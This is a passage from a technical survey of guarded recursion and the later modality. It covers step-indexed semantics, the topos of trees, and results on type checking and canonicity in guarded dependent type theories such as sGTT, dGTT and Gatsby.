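nat = 0 :: map (+1) nat,

where :: puts an element in front of a delayed stream and map (+1) adds 1 to every element. The right-hand side uses nat only to compute elements after the first, so as a function of nat it has type ▷Stream → Stream, and Y applies. The definition nat = nat fails, for the same reason as the identity function.

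### Silent or explicit delays

Delays in Nakano's calculus are silent, meaning that nothing in a program's text shows where they begin or end. This spares the programmer some work, but the type checker has to work out where the delays belong. *Discussing “A modality for recursion”* notes that Nakano left open whether any algorithm can check types in his system. It considers the existence of such an algorithm still very doubtful because of the system's unusual subtyping, and adds that most later work avoids subtyping.

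The alternative is to make delays explicit. In systems such as the one in *The Guarded Lambda-Calculus* (2016), the programmer writes one operator, usually called next, to turn data of type A into data of type ▷A, and another to apply a delayed function to a delayed argument. This makes checking easier, but the programmer must know where each operator belongs.

Curry's combinator shows why silent delays are hard to infer. The 2014 draft *Type Inference for Nakano's Modality* follows the standard method, which infers types for the smallest parts of a program and then makes them fit together. For λx. f(x x), the method finds a type with the fewest possible delays, in which x has type R. It finds the same type for both copies of this term, but then the first copy cannot accept the second as its argument, because the second needs x to have type ▷R. No substitution for type variables adds the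 missing delay, so the draft adds a new kind of variable to mark where a ▷ may still be inserted in a type. It presents the resulting algorithm as a way to decide which programs have a type in Nakano's system, which is a stronger claim than the doubts in the blog post would suggest.

Severi (2019), in *A Light Modality for Recursion*, keeps the delays silent but drops subtyping. A single rule gives every expression of type A the type ▷A as well, and the rules for functions allow any number of delays in front, provided that function, argument and result have the same number. Severi's system is slightly weaker than Nakano's. For example, the identity function has type (A → B) → (▷A → ▷B) in Nakano's system but not in Severi's. In return, type inference is decidable. The algorithm treats the number of delays at each place as an unknown integer and combines the usual matching of types with integer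 linear programming.

Severi shows that her system accepts several productive programs that Rocq's check rejects. Rocq requires each recursive call to be directly under a constructor such as ::, so it rejects a common definition of the Fibonacci numbers, which passes the stream being defined to a function that adds two streams. Her system rejects the function that keeps only the elements of a stream with a given property. It has to, because searching a stream of ones for zeros would never end.

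Other rejections are harder to defend. The function that returns the nth element of a stream always terminates, but each recursive call looks one step further into the stream, so its result has type ▷A where A is required. The function that collects the first n elements into a finite list fails in the same way. Some systems that mark delays explicitly can type both functions by adding operations that remove delays. Leaving delays unmarked in programs, as Severi's design does, therefore excludes some useful programs and also complicates the type checker.

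Tali is a recent language for probabilistic programs that characterize structured datasets (*Stochastic Summaries*, 2026). It uses silent delays for the more modest purpose of ensuring that every recursive call produces observable output. The type ▷ⁿA records n delays, and the checker may raise n but never lower it. The result of a recursive call carries at least one extra delay, so a function cannot return it directly and must place it inside a constructor. A simple inference procedure is enough for this limited purpose.

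### Finer timing than one step

A single delay is also a crude description of how output depends on input. Guatto (2018), in *A Generalized Modality for Recursion*, gives an example that defines the natural numbers and the positive numbers together:

nat = 0 :: pos
pos = map (+1) nat

The two definitions only name part of the earlier definition of nat. But if both streams arrive one step late, map (+1) nat also arrives late. It then has type ▷Stream, so it cannot serve as pos, which needs type Stream. Computing the streams by repeated substitution, starting from nothing, shows what happens.

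| Step | nat so far | pos so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | nothing |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0, 1 | 1, 2 |

Each stream grows forever, but only at every second step. The definition is productive, and ▷ alone cannot express this rhythm.

Guatto replaces ▷ with a family of modalities, one for each "time warp". A time warp p is a function on step numbers that never decreases and sends 0 to 0, with a continuity condition at infinity. At step n, the warped type contains as much data as the original type has at step p(n). The later modality is the warp p(n) = n − 1. In the example, the definition type-checks when nat gets a warp that advances at odd steps and pos gets one that advances at even steps. Guatto also generalizes Nakano's rule A ≤ ▷A, so that data warped by p may also count as data warped by q if p(n) ≥ q(n) at every step. Recursion still delays each self-reference by one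 step, as in Nakano's calculus.

The warp that sends every step to 0 describes a stream that never produces an element. The definition `nothing = nothing` is not allowed as an ordinary stream but is allowed at this type, and the rules ensure that no running program tries to read an element from it. Other warps describe streams with exactly five elements. The types record how much data a program produces by each step, not only whether it is productive.

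In Guatto's calculus, the programmer marks where a piece of code runs on a different schedule and annotates function arguments with types. The type checker finds the conversions between schedules, so the programmer doesn't have to write them. Guatto proves that this checking is decidable, although subtyping complicates it.

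## Why the rule is sound: propositions indexed by steps

Nakano's calculus derives the strong Löb axiom, (▷P → P) → P. To trust that derivation, we have to check that the calculus's rules never prove a falsehood, and for that we need to define what a proposition containing ▷ means. The usual approach is to record how many steps a proposition holds for, instead of simply whether it is true.

### Truth at a stage

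If a program runs forever, nobody can confirm by watching it that it never crashes, but for each number n we can check whether it crashes within its first n steps. Step-indexing represents the claim that the program never crashes by the set of all n for which it doesn't crash within its first n steps. A program that doesn't crash in its first ten steps also doesn't crash in its first nine, so the set is downward closed, meaning that it contains every number below each of its members.

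A step-indexed proposition is any downward-closed set of natural numbers. We call the numbers stages and say that P holds at stage n if n is in the set. P is valid if it holds at every stage. Bergwerf (2022), in *Circular lists in Iris ∗ deduction rules of ▷*, gives the connectives these meanings:

- "P and Q" holds at stage n if both do, and "P or Q" if at least one does.
- ⊥ holds at no stage.
- P → Q holds at stage n if, at every stage k ≤ n where P holds, Q holds too.
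- ▷P holds at stage 0 whatever P is, and it holds at stage n + 1 if P holds at stage n.

▷P holds at stage 0, and it holds at stage n+1 exactly when P holds at stage n. A stage counts the steps still available, so "later" means a smaller number. ▷P holds at stage 0 because, with no steps left, nothing can refute a claim about the next step.

The clause for implication covers all stages up to n because comparing P and Q at each stage separately may not give a downward-closed set. Suppose P holds at stages 0, 1 and 2, and Q only at stage 0. Comparing them separately would make P → Q true at stage 0, false at stages 1 and 2, and true again from stage 3 on, because P is false there. With the clause that covers all stages up to n, P → Q holds only at stage 0.

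### The soundness proof

To prove that (▷P → P) → P is valid, it is enough to show by induction on n that P holds at every stage n where ▷P → P holds.

1. Suppose ▷P → P holds at stage 0. By definition, ▷P holds at stage 0. Hence P holds at stage 0.
2. Assume the claim for stage n, and suppose ▷P → P holds at stage n + 1. By downward closure, ▷P → P also holds at stage n, so by the induction hypothesis P holds at stage n. Then ▷P holds at stage n + 1, by the definition of ▷. Hence P holds at stage n + 1.

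This is ordinary mathematical induction, carried out in the metatheory. Löb induction, which proves P while assuming ▷P, lets someone working inside the logic use the same argument without mentioning n.

The proof needs a first stage. Suppose the stages were all the integers, with ▷P holding at n exactly when P holds at n − 1. If P is false at every stage, so is ▷P, which means ▷P → P holds at every stage and the axiom fails. Index sets other than the natural numbers also work if no sequence of stages descends forever.

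### An example with three stages

Let P hold only at stages 0, 1 and 2. P might be the claim that a program does not crash, where that program crashes on its third step.

| Stage | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| ▷P | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| ▷P → P | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| (▷P → P) → P | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

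At stage 3, ▷P holds and P does not, so ▷P → P fails. At stage 4 both ▷P and P are false, but the implication still fails because holding at stage 4 requires holding at stage 3. The rows for P and ▷P → P are therefore identical, with both propositions holding only at stages 0, 1 and 2. The strong Löb axiom lets us infer P from ▷P → P, but since these are the same proposition here, the inference adds nothing new. It also cannot prove our false claim about the program, because its premise, ▷P → P, is not valid.

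The result in the example holds for every step-indexed proposition. Bergwerf points out that such a proposition is fully described by the number of stages at which it holds, which is either a natural number or infinity (∞). "And" takes the smaller of two numbers, "or" takes the larger, and ▷ adds 1. P → Q is ∞ if P's number is at most Q's, and otherwise it is Q's number. In the example, P is 3 and ▷P is 4, and since 4 is greater than 3, ▷P → P is 3. The same calculation works for any finite number. If P is ∞, so are ▷P and ▷P → P. Hence ▷P → P always equals P, and a user who proves ▷P → P outright has also proved P.

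Some familiar laws fail here. The negation of P is P → ⊥, which is 0 in the example, so "P or not P" is 3 rather than ∞. The logic is therefore intuitionistic, meaning it lacks the law of excluded middle. We also cannot cancel delays on both sides of an implication. If P is 1 and Q is 0, then ▷P → ▷Q is 1 but P → Q is 0, so the first does not imply the second.

A computer can decide which formulas built from these connectives are valid. Each letter in a formula can take infinitely many values, but only the order of the letters' values and the small gaps between them matter, so finitely many test cases are enough. Bergwerf's algorithm, which he verified in Rocq, either constructs a proof or returns numbers for which the formula fails. Clouston and Goré had already given a complete proof system for the same valid formulas in *Sequent Calculus in the Topos of Trees* (2015), though Bergwerf believed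 that his complete set of rules was new. They also showed that deciding validity is coNP-complete, as it is for ordinary propositional logic.

### Circular definitions

Without a delay, Curry's sentence is a proposition k with k = (k → X). Suppose X is 3. The right-hand side is ∞ if k is at most 3, and 3 if k is greater than 3. In both cases it differs from k, so no step-indexed proposition satisfies the definition. With a delay, the definition becomes k = (▷k → X). The right-hand side is now ∞ if k is at most 2, and 3 if k is 3 or more. The only solution is k = 3, so the delayed sentence is the same proposition as X.

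More generally, every guarded definition of a proposition has exactly one solution. Whether the proposition holds at stage 0 does not depend on the proposition itself, and whether it holds at stage n + 1 depends only on stages up to n.

Such definitions are useful for describing programs. Birkedal, Møgelberg and colleagues (2012), in *First steps in synthetic guarded domain theory*, define what it means for a program t to run correctly with respect to a condition Q on results. Leaving out the memory, which their version also tracks, the definition is:

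eval(t, Q) holds if either t is a finished value that satisfies Q, or t takes a step to some program t′ and ▷eval(t′, Q) holds.

At stage n, this rules out crashes and wrong results within the first n steps. A crashed program is not a value and cannot take a step, so eval fails for it at every stage.

Suppose t is a loop that steps to itself. To prove eval(t, Q) by Löb induction, we assume ▷eval(t, Q). Since t steps to t, the second alternative in the definition holds, which proves eval(t, Q). The proof works for every Q, including a Q that no value satisfies. This is correct because eval expresses a safety property, not a liveness property. It requires only that t never crashes and that any result satisfies Q, and the loop never returns a result.

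### From propositions to types

A proposition either holds at a stage or does not, but a type can have many elements. Birkedal and colleagues therefore interpret a type X as a sequence of sets X₀, X₁, X₂ and so on, where Xₙ contains what we can distinguish about the data at stage n. A restriction map from Xₙ₊₁ to Xₙ forgets the extra detail. (They number the stages from 1, but the numbering from 0 used above works equally well.)

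For streams of natural numbers, stage 0 contains single numbers, stage 1 pairs, stage 2 triples, and so on, and the restriction map drops the last number. A full stream consists of one element from each stage, where each element restricts to the one before. A function from X to Y consists of a function fₙ from Xₙ to Yₙ for each stage n, and these functions must commute with the restriction maps. The first n numbers of an output stream can therefore depend only on the first n numbers of the input stream.

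All such types and functions together form the topos of trees. A topos is a mathematical universe in which one can interpret higher-order logic. This one is named for trees because we can draw each element of Xₙ₊₁ as a child of the element of Xₙ to which it restricts.

Step-indexed propositions are the types that have at most one element at each stage. In our example, P has one element at stages 0, 1 and 2 and none afterwards. Downward closure follows from the restriction maps, because if Xₙ₊₁ has an element, the map sends it to an element of Xₙ.

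The later modality works as before. At stage 0, ▷X has a single dummy element *, and at stage n + 1 it has the elements of Xₙ. The function next maps X to ▷X by applying the restriction maps. There is no function from ▷X to X in general, because if X is the empty type, ▷X still has the element * at stage 0 and X has no element to send it to.

The model also gives a solution to S = ▷(S → Bool), although no ordinary set S equals its own set of functions to Bool, because an ordinary set has more such functions than elements. At stage 0, S has only a dummy element. At stage 1, it has the two functions from that element to Bool. Functions must agree with the restriction maps, and Bool is the same at every stage, so a function's value at stage 0 determines its values at all later stages. This excludes the other functions that an ordinary set would have, so S still has two elements at every later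 stage.

### Building the fixed point

Let f be a function from ▷X to X. Its fixed point is an element x of X with x = f(next x), and we can build it one stage at a time:

x₀ = f₀(*), x₁ = f₁(x₀), x₂ = f₂(x₁), and so on.

At stage n + 1, an element of ▷X is an element of Xₙ, so f can take xₙ as its input. For the earlier definition nat = 0 :: map (+1) nat, this gives x₀ = (0), x₁ = (0, 1) and x₂ = (0, 1, 2).

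Each xₙ₊₁ restricts to xₙ. Restricting x₁ = f₁(x₀) gives f₀(*), which is x₀, because f agrees with the restriction maps, and the same argument works at each later stage. The fixed point is also unique. If y = f(next y), then y₀ must be f₀(*) and yₙ₊₁ must be fₙ₊₁(yₙ), so y equals x at every stage.

If X is a proposition, this construction is the soundness proof again, since it shows stage by stage that P has an element. Palombi and Sterling (2022), in *Classifying Topoi in Synthetic Guarded Domain Theory*, prove a more general connection. In any topos with a suitable later modality, Löb induction holds for propositions if and only if every function from ▷X to X has a unique fixed point. One direction is immediate, because propositions are among the types. For the other direction, they apply Löb induction to the statement "exactly one x satisfies x = f(next x)":

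1. Assume that the statement holds later. This gives a delayed element u of type ▷X, which later turns out to be the unique solution.
2. Let x = f(u). Later, u's value z satisfies z = f(next z), which is f(u), which is x. So u = next x, and therefore x = f(next x).
3. If y is any solution, then later it equals the unique solution, so next y = u. Hence y = f(next y) = f(u) = x.

This proves that exactly one solution exists, but a program needs the solution itself. We can get it from the principle of unique choice, which holds in every topos. If exactly one element satisfies a condition, the principle lets us define a function that picks that element. The result also saves work when building a new model, because Löb induction is easier to check than the existence of fixed points for all types.

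### The resemblance to Banach's theorem

Stefan Banach's fixed-point theorem applies to any function from a non-empty, complete metric space to itself that multiplies distances by at most some fixed factor below 1. (A complete space has no missing limit points.) Such a function has exactly one fixed point, and we approach it by applying the function repeatedly from any starting point.

Let the distance between two streams be 1/2ⁿ if they agree on exactly the first n elements. The streams 0, 1, 2, 3, … and 0, 1, 5, 6, … have distance 1/4. If we add 1 to every element and put 0 in front, we get 0, 1, 2, 3, … and 0, 1, 2, 6, …, which have distance 1/8. If a function uses its argument only later, its outputs agree on at least one more element than its inputs, so it at least halves distances.

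Palombi and Sterling recount that researchers used metric spaces and Banach's theorem to give meaning to recursive programs before turning to the topos of trees. Birkedal and colleagues show that these spaces form part of the topos, where ▷ corresponds to halving all distances. The only exception is the empty space, which stays empty when we halve its distances, whereas ▷ gives the empty type an element at stage 0. This is why Banach's theorem must assume a non-empty space. The construction above does not need that assumption because, for any f from ▷X to X, f₀(*) is an element of X₀.

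The two settings also differ in what happens when a function is applied repeatedly. Halving a positive real number again and again brings it closer to 0, but it never becomes 0. In the topos, n + 1 applications of f settle everything visible at stage n. Birkedal and colleagues use this to prove, inside the logic, that every such function becomes constant after some finite number of applications. This is false for ordinary functions that shrink distances.

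### How the indices disappeared

Andrew Appel and David McAllester introduced the indexed model of recursive types in 2001 while working on proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a machine-checkable proof that it is safe to run. Earlier models of recursive types required a large body of computability theory that would have had to be formalized first. Appel and McAllester instead treated a type as a set of pairs (k, v), where the value v behaves like a member of the type for k steps. This made most of that theory unnecessary, but users had to do arithmetic with k throughout their proofs.

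In 2007, Appel, Paul-André Melliès, Christopher Richards and Jérôme Vouillon hid this arithmetic behind a modality. According to the blog post *Discussing “A very modal model of a modern, major, general type system”*, they introduced both the symbol ▷ and the name "later". They wanted to model programs that store data in memory, which involves a circularity: to describe the memory we must say what type of value each location holds, but what a type means depends on the memory. They broke the circle with the modality and a description of memory that includes a step counter. Users could then write ▷P instead of a statement about k − 1. Their Löb rule says that if ▷P → P is a theorem, so is P. This is weaker than the strong Löb axiom, which also implies P → ▷P. They did not want P → ▷P for every P, since a fact about memory can stop being true when the program frees a location. (The blog post's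 author suspects that their logic is really a form of provability logic.)

Derek Dreyer, Amal Ahmed and Lars Birkedal extended the approach in 2009 to logical relations, which are used to prove that two programs behave alike. A logical relation defines, for each type, when two programs of that type count as equivalent. Their logic, LSLR, let users define such relations and reason about them without calculating with indices. It allowed recursive predicates but not recursive types, because every type had to be the same at all stages. The circular description of memory therefore still needed a construction outside the logic.

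According to Birkedal and colleagues, one earlier method solved the circular equation in a metric space, then returned to ordinary sets and explicit indices for the rest of the model. It also required proving that each function involved never increases distances. The topos of trees makes both tasks unnecessary, because users can define recursive types inside the logic and every function in the topos automatically respects the stages.

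Birkedal and colleagues demonstrate this on a language with recursive types, polymorphism and memory cells that can hold functions. Their definition of what each type means looks almost like a naive one in ordinary set theory, and ▷ appears explicitly only in the clauses for recursive types and memory cells. The circular equation for memory has a solution only with a delay, so if a cell has type τ, we know only that its contents will belong to τ later. But reading the cell takes one step, and by then the contents do belong to τ. The logic hides the step numbers, but the user still has to match each ▷ with a step that the program takes.

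## Guarded recursion in dependent type theory

A type theory can offer the fixed points of the topos of trees through a constant, lob : (▷A → A) → A, so that programmers can use them without thinking about stages. It also needs the two operators for explicit delays, next : A → ▷A and the application operator ⊛ : ▷(A → B) → ▷A → ▷B. Two equations describe how the three compute:

next f ⊛ next a = next (f a)

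lob f = f (next (lob f))

The next in the second equation marks the recursive call as one step late.

### Guarded streams

Streams with a delayed tail, as in Nakano's calculus, are called guarded streams. For natural numbers, their type is

GStr = Nat × ▷GStr.

The operator :: has type Nat → ▷GStr → GStr, head has type GStr → Nat, and tail has type GStr → ▷GStr. The stream of natural numbers is from 0, where "from n" counts upwards from n:

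from = lob (λr. λn. n :: (r ⊛ next (n + 1))).

In this definition, `r` stands for the function `from` itself, delayed by one step, so `r` has type `▷(Nat → GStr)`. Its argument `next (n + 1)` has type `▷Nat`, so `r ⊛ next (n + 1)` has type `▷GStr`, the type that `::` requires for a tail. The function we pass to `lob` therefore has type `▷(Nat → GStr) → (Nat → GStr)`, and `lob` returns a function of type `Nat → GStr`. Unfolding `lob` once gives `from 0 = 0 :: next (from 1)`.

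Defining a stream as its own tail, s = tail s, would give the program lob (λs. tail s). The type checker rejects tail s because s has type ▷GStr and tail takes an argument of type GStr. We could instead apply tail under the delay and write next tail ⊛ s, but this has type ▷▷GStr, and the function passed to lob must return a GStr. The rejection is right because every constant stream satisfies s = tail s, so the equation does not determine the stream's elements.

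*The Guarded Lambda-Calculus* gives a subtler pair of examples. Folding a strip of paper repeatedly in the same direction produces a sequence of left and right folds, which we can write as 1s and 0s. If toggle is the stream 1, 0, 1, 0, … and interleave takes elements alternately from two streams, then

folds = interleave toggle folds

defines this sequence. Since interleave needs the head of its first argument immediately but its second argument only later, it has type GStr → ▷GStr → GStr, and the definition passes. If we swap the arguments and write folds = interleave folds toggle, the self-reference is in a place that needs GStr, and the type checker rejects it. Any stream whose tail is the paperfolding sequence satisfies the swapped equation, whatever its first element. Rocq's syntactic check rejects both definitions.

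### Looking ahead in a stream

The types of guarded streams also exclude some harmless functions. This one drops every other element of a stream:

every2nd (x :: x′ :: xs) = x :: every2nd xs.

The function that returns every other element of a stream is productive, since it needs only two elements of input for each element of output. But the second element of its result is the third element of the input, which comes after two delays and so has type ▷▷Nat, whereas the result needs ▷Nat. Sterling and Harper (2018), in *Guarded Computational Type Theory*, describe the restriction in terms of reads and writes. A function between guarded streams can read at most one element for each element it writes, while a productive function may read any finite number. The restriction suits programs that react to events, because they must not respond to an event before it happens. It is unnecessary for a stream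 whose definition is already complete.

Robert Atkey and Conor McBride found a remedy in 2013. They introduced clocks, each with its own later modality ▷κ, where κ is the name of the clock. Guarded streams on the clock κ satisfy GStrκ = Nat × ▷κ GStrκ. The type ∀κ. A contains data that is of type A whatever clock we choose for κ. Sterling and Harper list two principles for this quantifier:

- ∀κ. ▷κ A is isomorphic to ∀κ. A.
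- ∀κ. A is the same as A if A does not mention κ. This is called clock irrelevance.

Ordinary infinite streams then have the type Str = ∀κ. GStrκ. Taking the tail on every clock gives an element of ∀κ. ▷κ GStrκ, and the isomorphism removes the delay, so tail has type Str → Str. Taking the head gives an element of ∀κ. Nat, which clock irrelevance identifies with Nat. With these operations, every2nd has type Str → Str.

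Delays remain meaningful despite the isomorphism, because a programmer may quantify over the clock κ only where κ appears in no assumption. In a recursive definition, the self-reference is an assumption of type ▷κ A, which contains κ, so the programmer cannot remove the delay by quantifying over κ.

*The Guarded Lambda-Calculus* uses a single clock and replaces the quantifier with a modality ■, now usually called "always". (Many papers write it □, but it has nothing to do with provability.) An element of ■A is an element of A that is available in full now. In the topos of trees, ■X has the same elements at every stage, namely the complete elements of X, which have one component for each stage. A complete element of ▷X is the dummy element followed by a complete element of X, so ■▷X is isomorphic to ■X. If we define Str as ■GStr, we can write

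every2nd = lob (λg. λs. head s :: (g ⊛ next (tail (tail s)))).

The argument s is an ordinary stream, so tail (tail s) is available now, and next delays it only to match g. This version returns a guarded stream. The box operator then turns the result into an ordinary stream, which is allowed because every ▷ in the type of s occurs under a ■.

A single clock is enough for streams, but a tree that is infinitely deep and infinitely broad needs two independent clocks. However, clocks require side conditions about which clocks occur where, which *The Guarded Lambda-Calculus* calls a notorious source of error. It instead uses a box operator, which has to carry a list of substitutions for free variables.

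Some productive definitions need rewriting even with ■. The Thue–Morse sequence 0, 1, 1, 0, … satisfies t = 0 :: tail (h t), where h replaces each 0 by 0, 1 and each 1 by 1, 0. The definition is productive only because h writes two elements for each one it reads, and h's type does not record this. If we unfold the definition once by hand, we get t = 0 :: 1 :: h (tail (h t)), which the type checker can accept.

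### Types that mention delayed values

Agda and Rocq are based on dependent type theory, where types can depend on values. For example, Vec n is the type of lists with exactly n elements. Suppose f is a delayed function that returns a list of type Vec n for each number n, and a is a delayed number of type ▷Nat. Then f ⊛ a should be a delayed list of length a. But we cannot write its type as ▷(Vec a), because Vec takes a number and a is only a delayed number.

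Aleš Bizjak and colleagues solved this in 2016 with delayed substitutions. They write the type as ▷[n ← a]. Vec n, where n stands for the number that a will provide after one step. Types and programs under a delay can carry lists of these substitutions, and the theory needs extra equations to simplify and rearrange them.

In 2017 Patrick Bahr, Hans Bugge Grathwohl and Rasmus Møgelberg replaced the lists with ticks. A tick α is a variable that represents one step passing. An element a of ▷A behaves like a function that takes a tick and returns an element of A, so when a is a delayed number, a[α] is the number available once the step has passed. The delayed list is λα. f[α](a[α]), and its body has type Vec (a[α]). If x has type ▷▷A, the program λα. x[α][α] would remove two delays after only one step. To prevent this, the rule for applying a term to α does not let that term use α or anything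 introduced after α.

Rules that hide part of the context in this way make it hard to prove that one can safely substitute a program for a variable. *Multimodal Dependent Type Theory* avoids both such rules and delayed substitutions. It presents MTT, a framework that takes a description of the desired modalities and produces a type theory with them. Each variable is marked with the modality under which it is available. To build an element of ▷A, a programmer works behind a "lock" for ▷, where variables marked ▷ are usable. Unmarked variables are usable there too, which gives the function next. In the example, we unpack f and a into marked variables f′ and a′, and behind the lock f′(a′) has type Vec a′. The resulting theory also rejects the stream s = tail s, because s is marked ▷ and the definition uses it without a lock.

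MTT also lets one put ordinary types and types that vary from stage to stage in separate "modes", connected by modalities. One can define a stream by guarded recursion in the staged mode and then move it to the ordinary mode, where its tail has no delay. *Multimodal Dependent Type Theory* proves that the resulting type has the defining property of ordinary streams: any function that turns a state into an element and a next state determines exactly one function from states to streams. In earlier work, this result required a separate proof that the element type did not vary between stages.

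### Why a type checker cannot always unfold lob

MTT has two properties that type theorists want, canonicity and normalization. Canonicity means that every closed program of type Nat, one with no free variables, computes to a numeral. Normalization means that an algorithm brings every program into a standard form, which makes type checking decidable. But no choice of modalities gives lob, so *Multimodal Dependent Type Theory* adds it as an axiom, and the canonicity proof then no longer applies.

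The difficulty comes from equality. A dependent type checker should accept a program of type Vec (2 + 2) where one of type Vec 4 is required, so it must work out that 2 + 2 and 4 are equal. Equalities the checker must find by itself are called definitional. A propositional equality is a type, and the user must prove it and invoke the proof where it is needed.

If lob f = f (next (lob f)) is definitional, a checker that compares streams by unfolding them may never finish. It can unfold from 0 to 0 :: next (from 1), then unfold from 1, and so on. A cleverer checker might know when to stop, but Gratzer and Birkedal, in *A stratified approach to Löb induction*, showed in 2022 that no checker can do so in every case. Their theorem is about Martin-Löf type theory, the standard dependent type theory, extended with ▷, next, ⊛ and lob. It has three hypotheses:

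- The equation lob f = f (next (lob f)) is definitional.
- There is a type S with a definitional isomorphism between S and Nat × ▷S.
- For closed programs M and N, next M and next N are definitionally equal only if M and N are.

Under these hypotheses, definitional equality is undecidable, and hence so is type checking. The last hypothesis, which seems the most demanding, holds in the topos of trees and follows in any guarded type theory that has ■, where we can cancel the delay. Gratzer and Birkedal report that all guarded type theories in the literature satisfied it.

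The proof turns a function f on the natural numbers into a stream that lists its values:

go f = lob (λr. λn. f n :: (r ⊛ next (n + 1))), and tabulate f = go f 0.

Gratzer and Birkedal state that tabulate f and tabulate g are definitionally equal exactly when f and g agree on every number. No algorithm can decide this for all pairs of functions. For example, f(n) could be 1 if a given machine halts within n steps and 0 otherwise, while g(n) is always 0. Deciding whether f and g agree on every number would then mean deciding whether the machine ever halts.

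One direction of this claim is clear, since equal streams have equal nth elements, and cancelling the delays gives f n = g n. The other direction is too strong, because a computer can list all derivations of definitional equalities but cannot list all pairs of functions that agree everywhere. We can still prove the theorem with a slightly different stream. Let the stream simulate a machine, with one element for each step, which is 0 while the machine runs. If the machine halts with answer 0 or 1, the stream repeats that answer forever. Compare this stream with the same simulation started in the state "halted with answer 0". If the machine halts with 0, finitely many unfoldings make the two streams identical, so they are definitionally equal. If it halts with 1, some element differs, so they are not. A decision procedure for equality would therefore separate the machines that halt with 0 from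 those that halt with 1. By a standard result, no algorithm that always gives an answer can do this.

Banning the unfolding altogether causes a different problem, because canonicity then fails. The program lob (λx. 3) is closed and has type Nat, but it is equal to 3 only by unfolding, so without a definitional equation for lob it is stuck.

### Separate theories for checking and running

Sterling and Harper had already given up decidable checking. In their theory a type specifies how an untyped program behaves, and in general no algorithm can decide whether a program meets its specification. In return, programs run, every closed boolean computes to true or false, and delaying a program requires no special syntax. They also split Atkey and McBride's quantifier in two. One version is a type of functions that take a clock as an argument, which one needs to define GStrκ for each κ. The other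 is an intersection of types over all clocks, which satisfies clock irrelevance.

Gratzer and Birkedal instead use two theories, both based on MTT. The static theory, sGTT, has lob and a propositional version of its equation. Its type checking is decidable, but it lacks canonicity. The dynamic theory, dGTT, makes the equation definitional, so programs run but type checking is undecidable. A user writes and checks a program in sGTT, then runs it in dGTT. This is safe because every sGTT program is also a dGTT program, and because the standard models, including the topos of trees, satisfy both theories.

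A stream such as `from 0` has no finite final form, so dGTT has a modified form of canonicity called guarded canonicity. Evaluation starts with some fuel and uses one unit for each ▷ it passes. When the fuel runs out, everything counts as equal and evaluation stops. A closed program of type Nat under n delays yields a numeral when evaluation starts with n + 1 units. The fuel belongs to the typing context and does not count individual computation steps.

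To test whether sGTT is usable, Gratzer and Birkedal reconstructed the main operations of Lustre, a language for synchronous programs in which a stream may produce values at some steps and not at others. The propositional equation was enough for their proofs. In the slides for their 2022 talk on the paper, they call the work surprisingly feasible but add that mechanizing it would need more convenient notation. In the paper's example of a stream of natural numbers, it is hard to verify in sGTT that the second element is 1, whereas in dGTT this follows by computation.

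Clocked type theory, the family of theories that uses ticks, keeps everything in one system. It allows lob to unfold only at the outermost level, roughly once the program has quantified over the relevant clock. In tabulate f, only the outer lob would unfold, so the no-go theorem does not apply. Under other assumptions, the user has only the propositional equation, as in sGTT.

### Deriving lob in Gatsby

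*A modal deconstruction of Löb induction* (2024) presents Gatsby, a theory that derives lob from simpler principles. The paper first explains that MTT's modalities are not enough to derive lob, because MTT allows a reading in which ▷A is just A. Under that reading, a derivable lob would have the type of the unrestricted operator Y, which makes every type inhabited.

The derivation uses a proposition called acc, which states that ▷ⁿ⊥ holds for some number n. In the topos of trees, ▷ⁿ⊥ holds at exactly the stages below n. At stage k we can therefore take n = k + 1, so acc holds at every stage, although no single n works for all of them. Given acc, we can construct a fixed point of any f of type ▷A → A by induction on n.

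1. If n is 0, then ⊥ holds, and anything follows from it.
2. If ▷ⁿ⁺¹⊥ holds, then ▷ⁿ⊥ holds one step later. By the induction hypothesis, f has a fixed point one step later. Call this delayed element x. Then f x is a fixed point now.

acc guarantees that n exists but does not give its value, and a program cannot normally use such a hidden number to construct data. It can here because f has at most one fixed point, so the result does not depend on the choice of n. Gatsby extends homotopy type theory, which allows this kind of argument.

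Gatsby cannot prove acc outright, since this would make lob available everywhere and bring back the conflict with decidable checking. Instead, it adds one rule, which makes a new modality turn every type into a type with a single element. This rule lets one prove acc at each particular stage. A user who wants a finite part of a result can therefore choose a late enough stage, which again works like fuel.

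Most programs don't need to mention acc. A type A is accessible if it is equivalent to acc → A, so assuming acc makes no difference to it. For accessible types, lob works without that assumption. Natural numbers and booleans are accessible, and pairs, functions, ▷ and ■ preserve accessibility. *A modal deconstruction of Löb induction* shows that Gatsby can encode every program of Martin-Löf type theory with ▷, ■ and a propositionally unfolding lob. It also proves that Gatsby is consistent, but leaves canonicity and normalization as conjectures. For example, the paper defines a program that extracts the third number from the stream of Fibonacci numbers. One can prove that this number is 1, but the claim that the program computes to the numeral 1 relies on the canonicity conjecture. In his talk of the same title, Gratzer (2025) likewise claimed only "good evidence" for canonicity and normalization.

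| Theory | Equation for lob | Canonicity | Normalization and decidable checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| sGTT | propositional | fails | proved |
| dGTT | definitional | proved, with fuel | impossible |
| Clocked cubical type theory | definitional at the outermost level, otherwise propositional | conjectured | conjectured |
| Gatsby | propositional, on accessible types | conjectured | conjectured |

Clocked cubical type theory is a version of clocked type theory based, like Gatsby, on homotopy type theory. Its many clocks let it encode nested infinite types that Gatsby cannot encode directly, but Gatsby has more modalities and a simpler model.

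Software for these theories is at different stages. A prototype proof assistant for MTT implements sGTT. Agda has a version of clocked type theory. In 2022, lob was still an axiom in that version, without even the outermost unfolding. Niccolò Veltri and Andrea Vezzosi nevertheless used guarded cubical Agda in 2020 to formalize the π-calculus, a model of communicating processes. Gratzer and Birkedal take the substantial proofs completed under such conditions as further evidence that a propositional equation is enough in practice. The 2024 draft on Gatsby leaves an implementation to future work. Rocq has no built-in later modality, so Iris defines one from step-indexed propositions.

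## How the later modality differs from provability

The type theories above have the strong Löb axiom for ▷, whereas PA proves only Löb's formula for □. The table compares the two modalities. "Holds" means that the principle holds for all P and Q, and □ stands for ▷ in the last column.

| Principle | Provability (□ in GL) | Later (▷) |
|---|---|---|
| □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q) | holds | holds |
| P → □P | fails | holds |
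| □P → □□P | holds | holds |
| □P → P | fails | fails |
| □(□P → P) → □P (Löb's formula) | holds | holds |
| (□P → P) → P (strong Löb axiom) | fails | holds |

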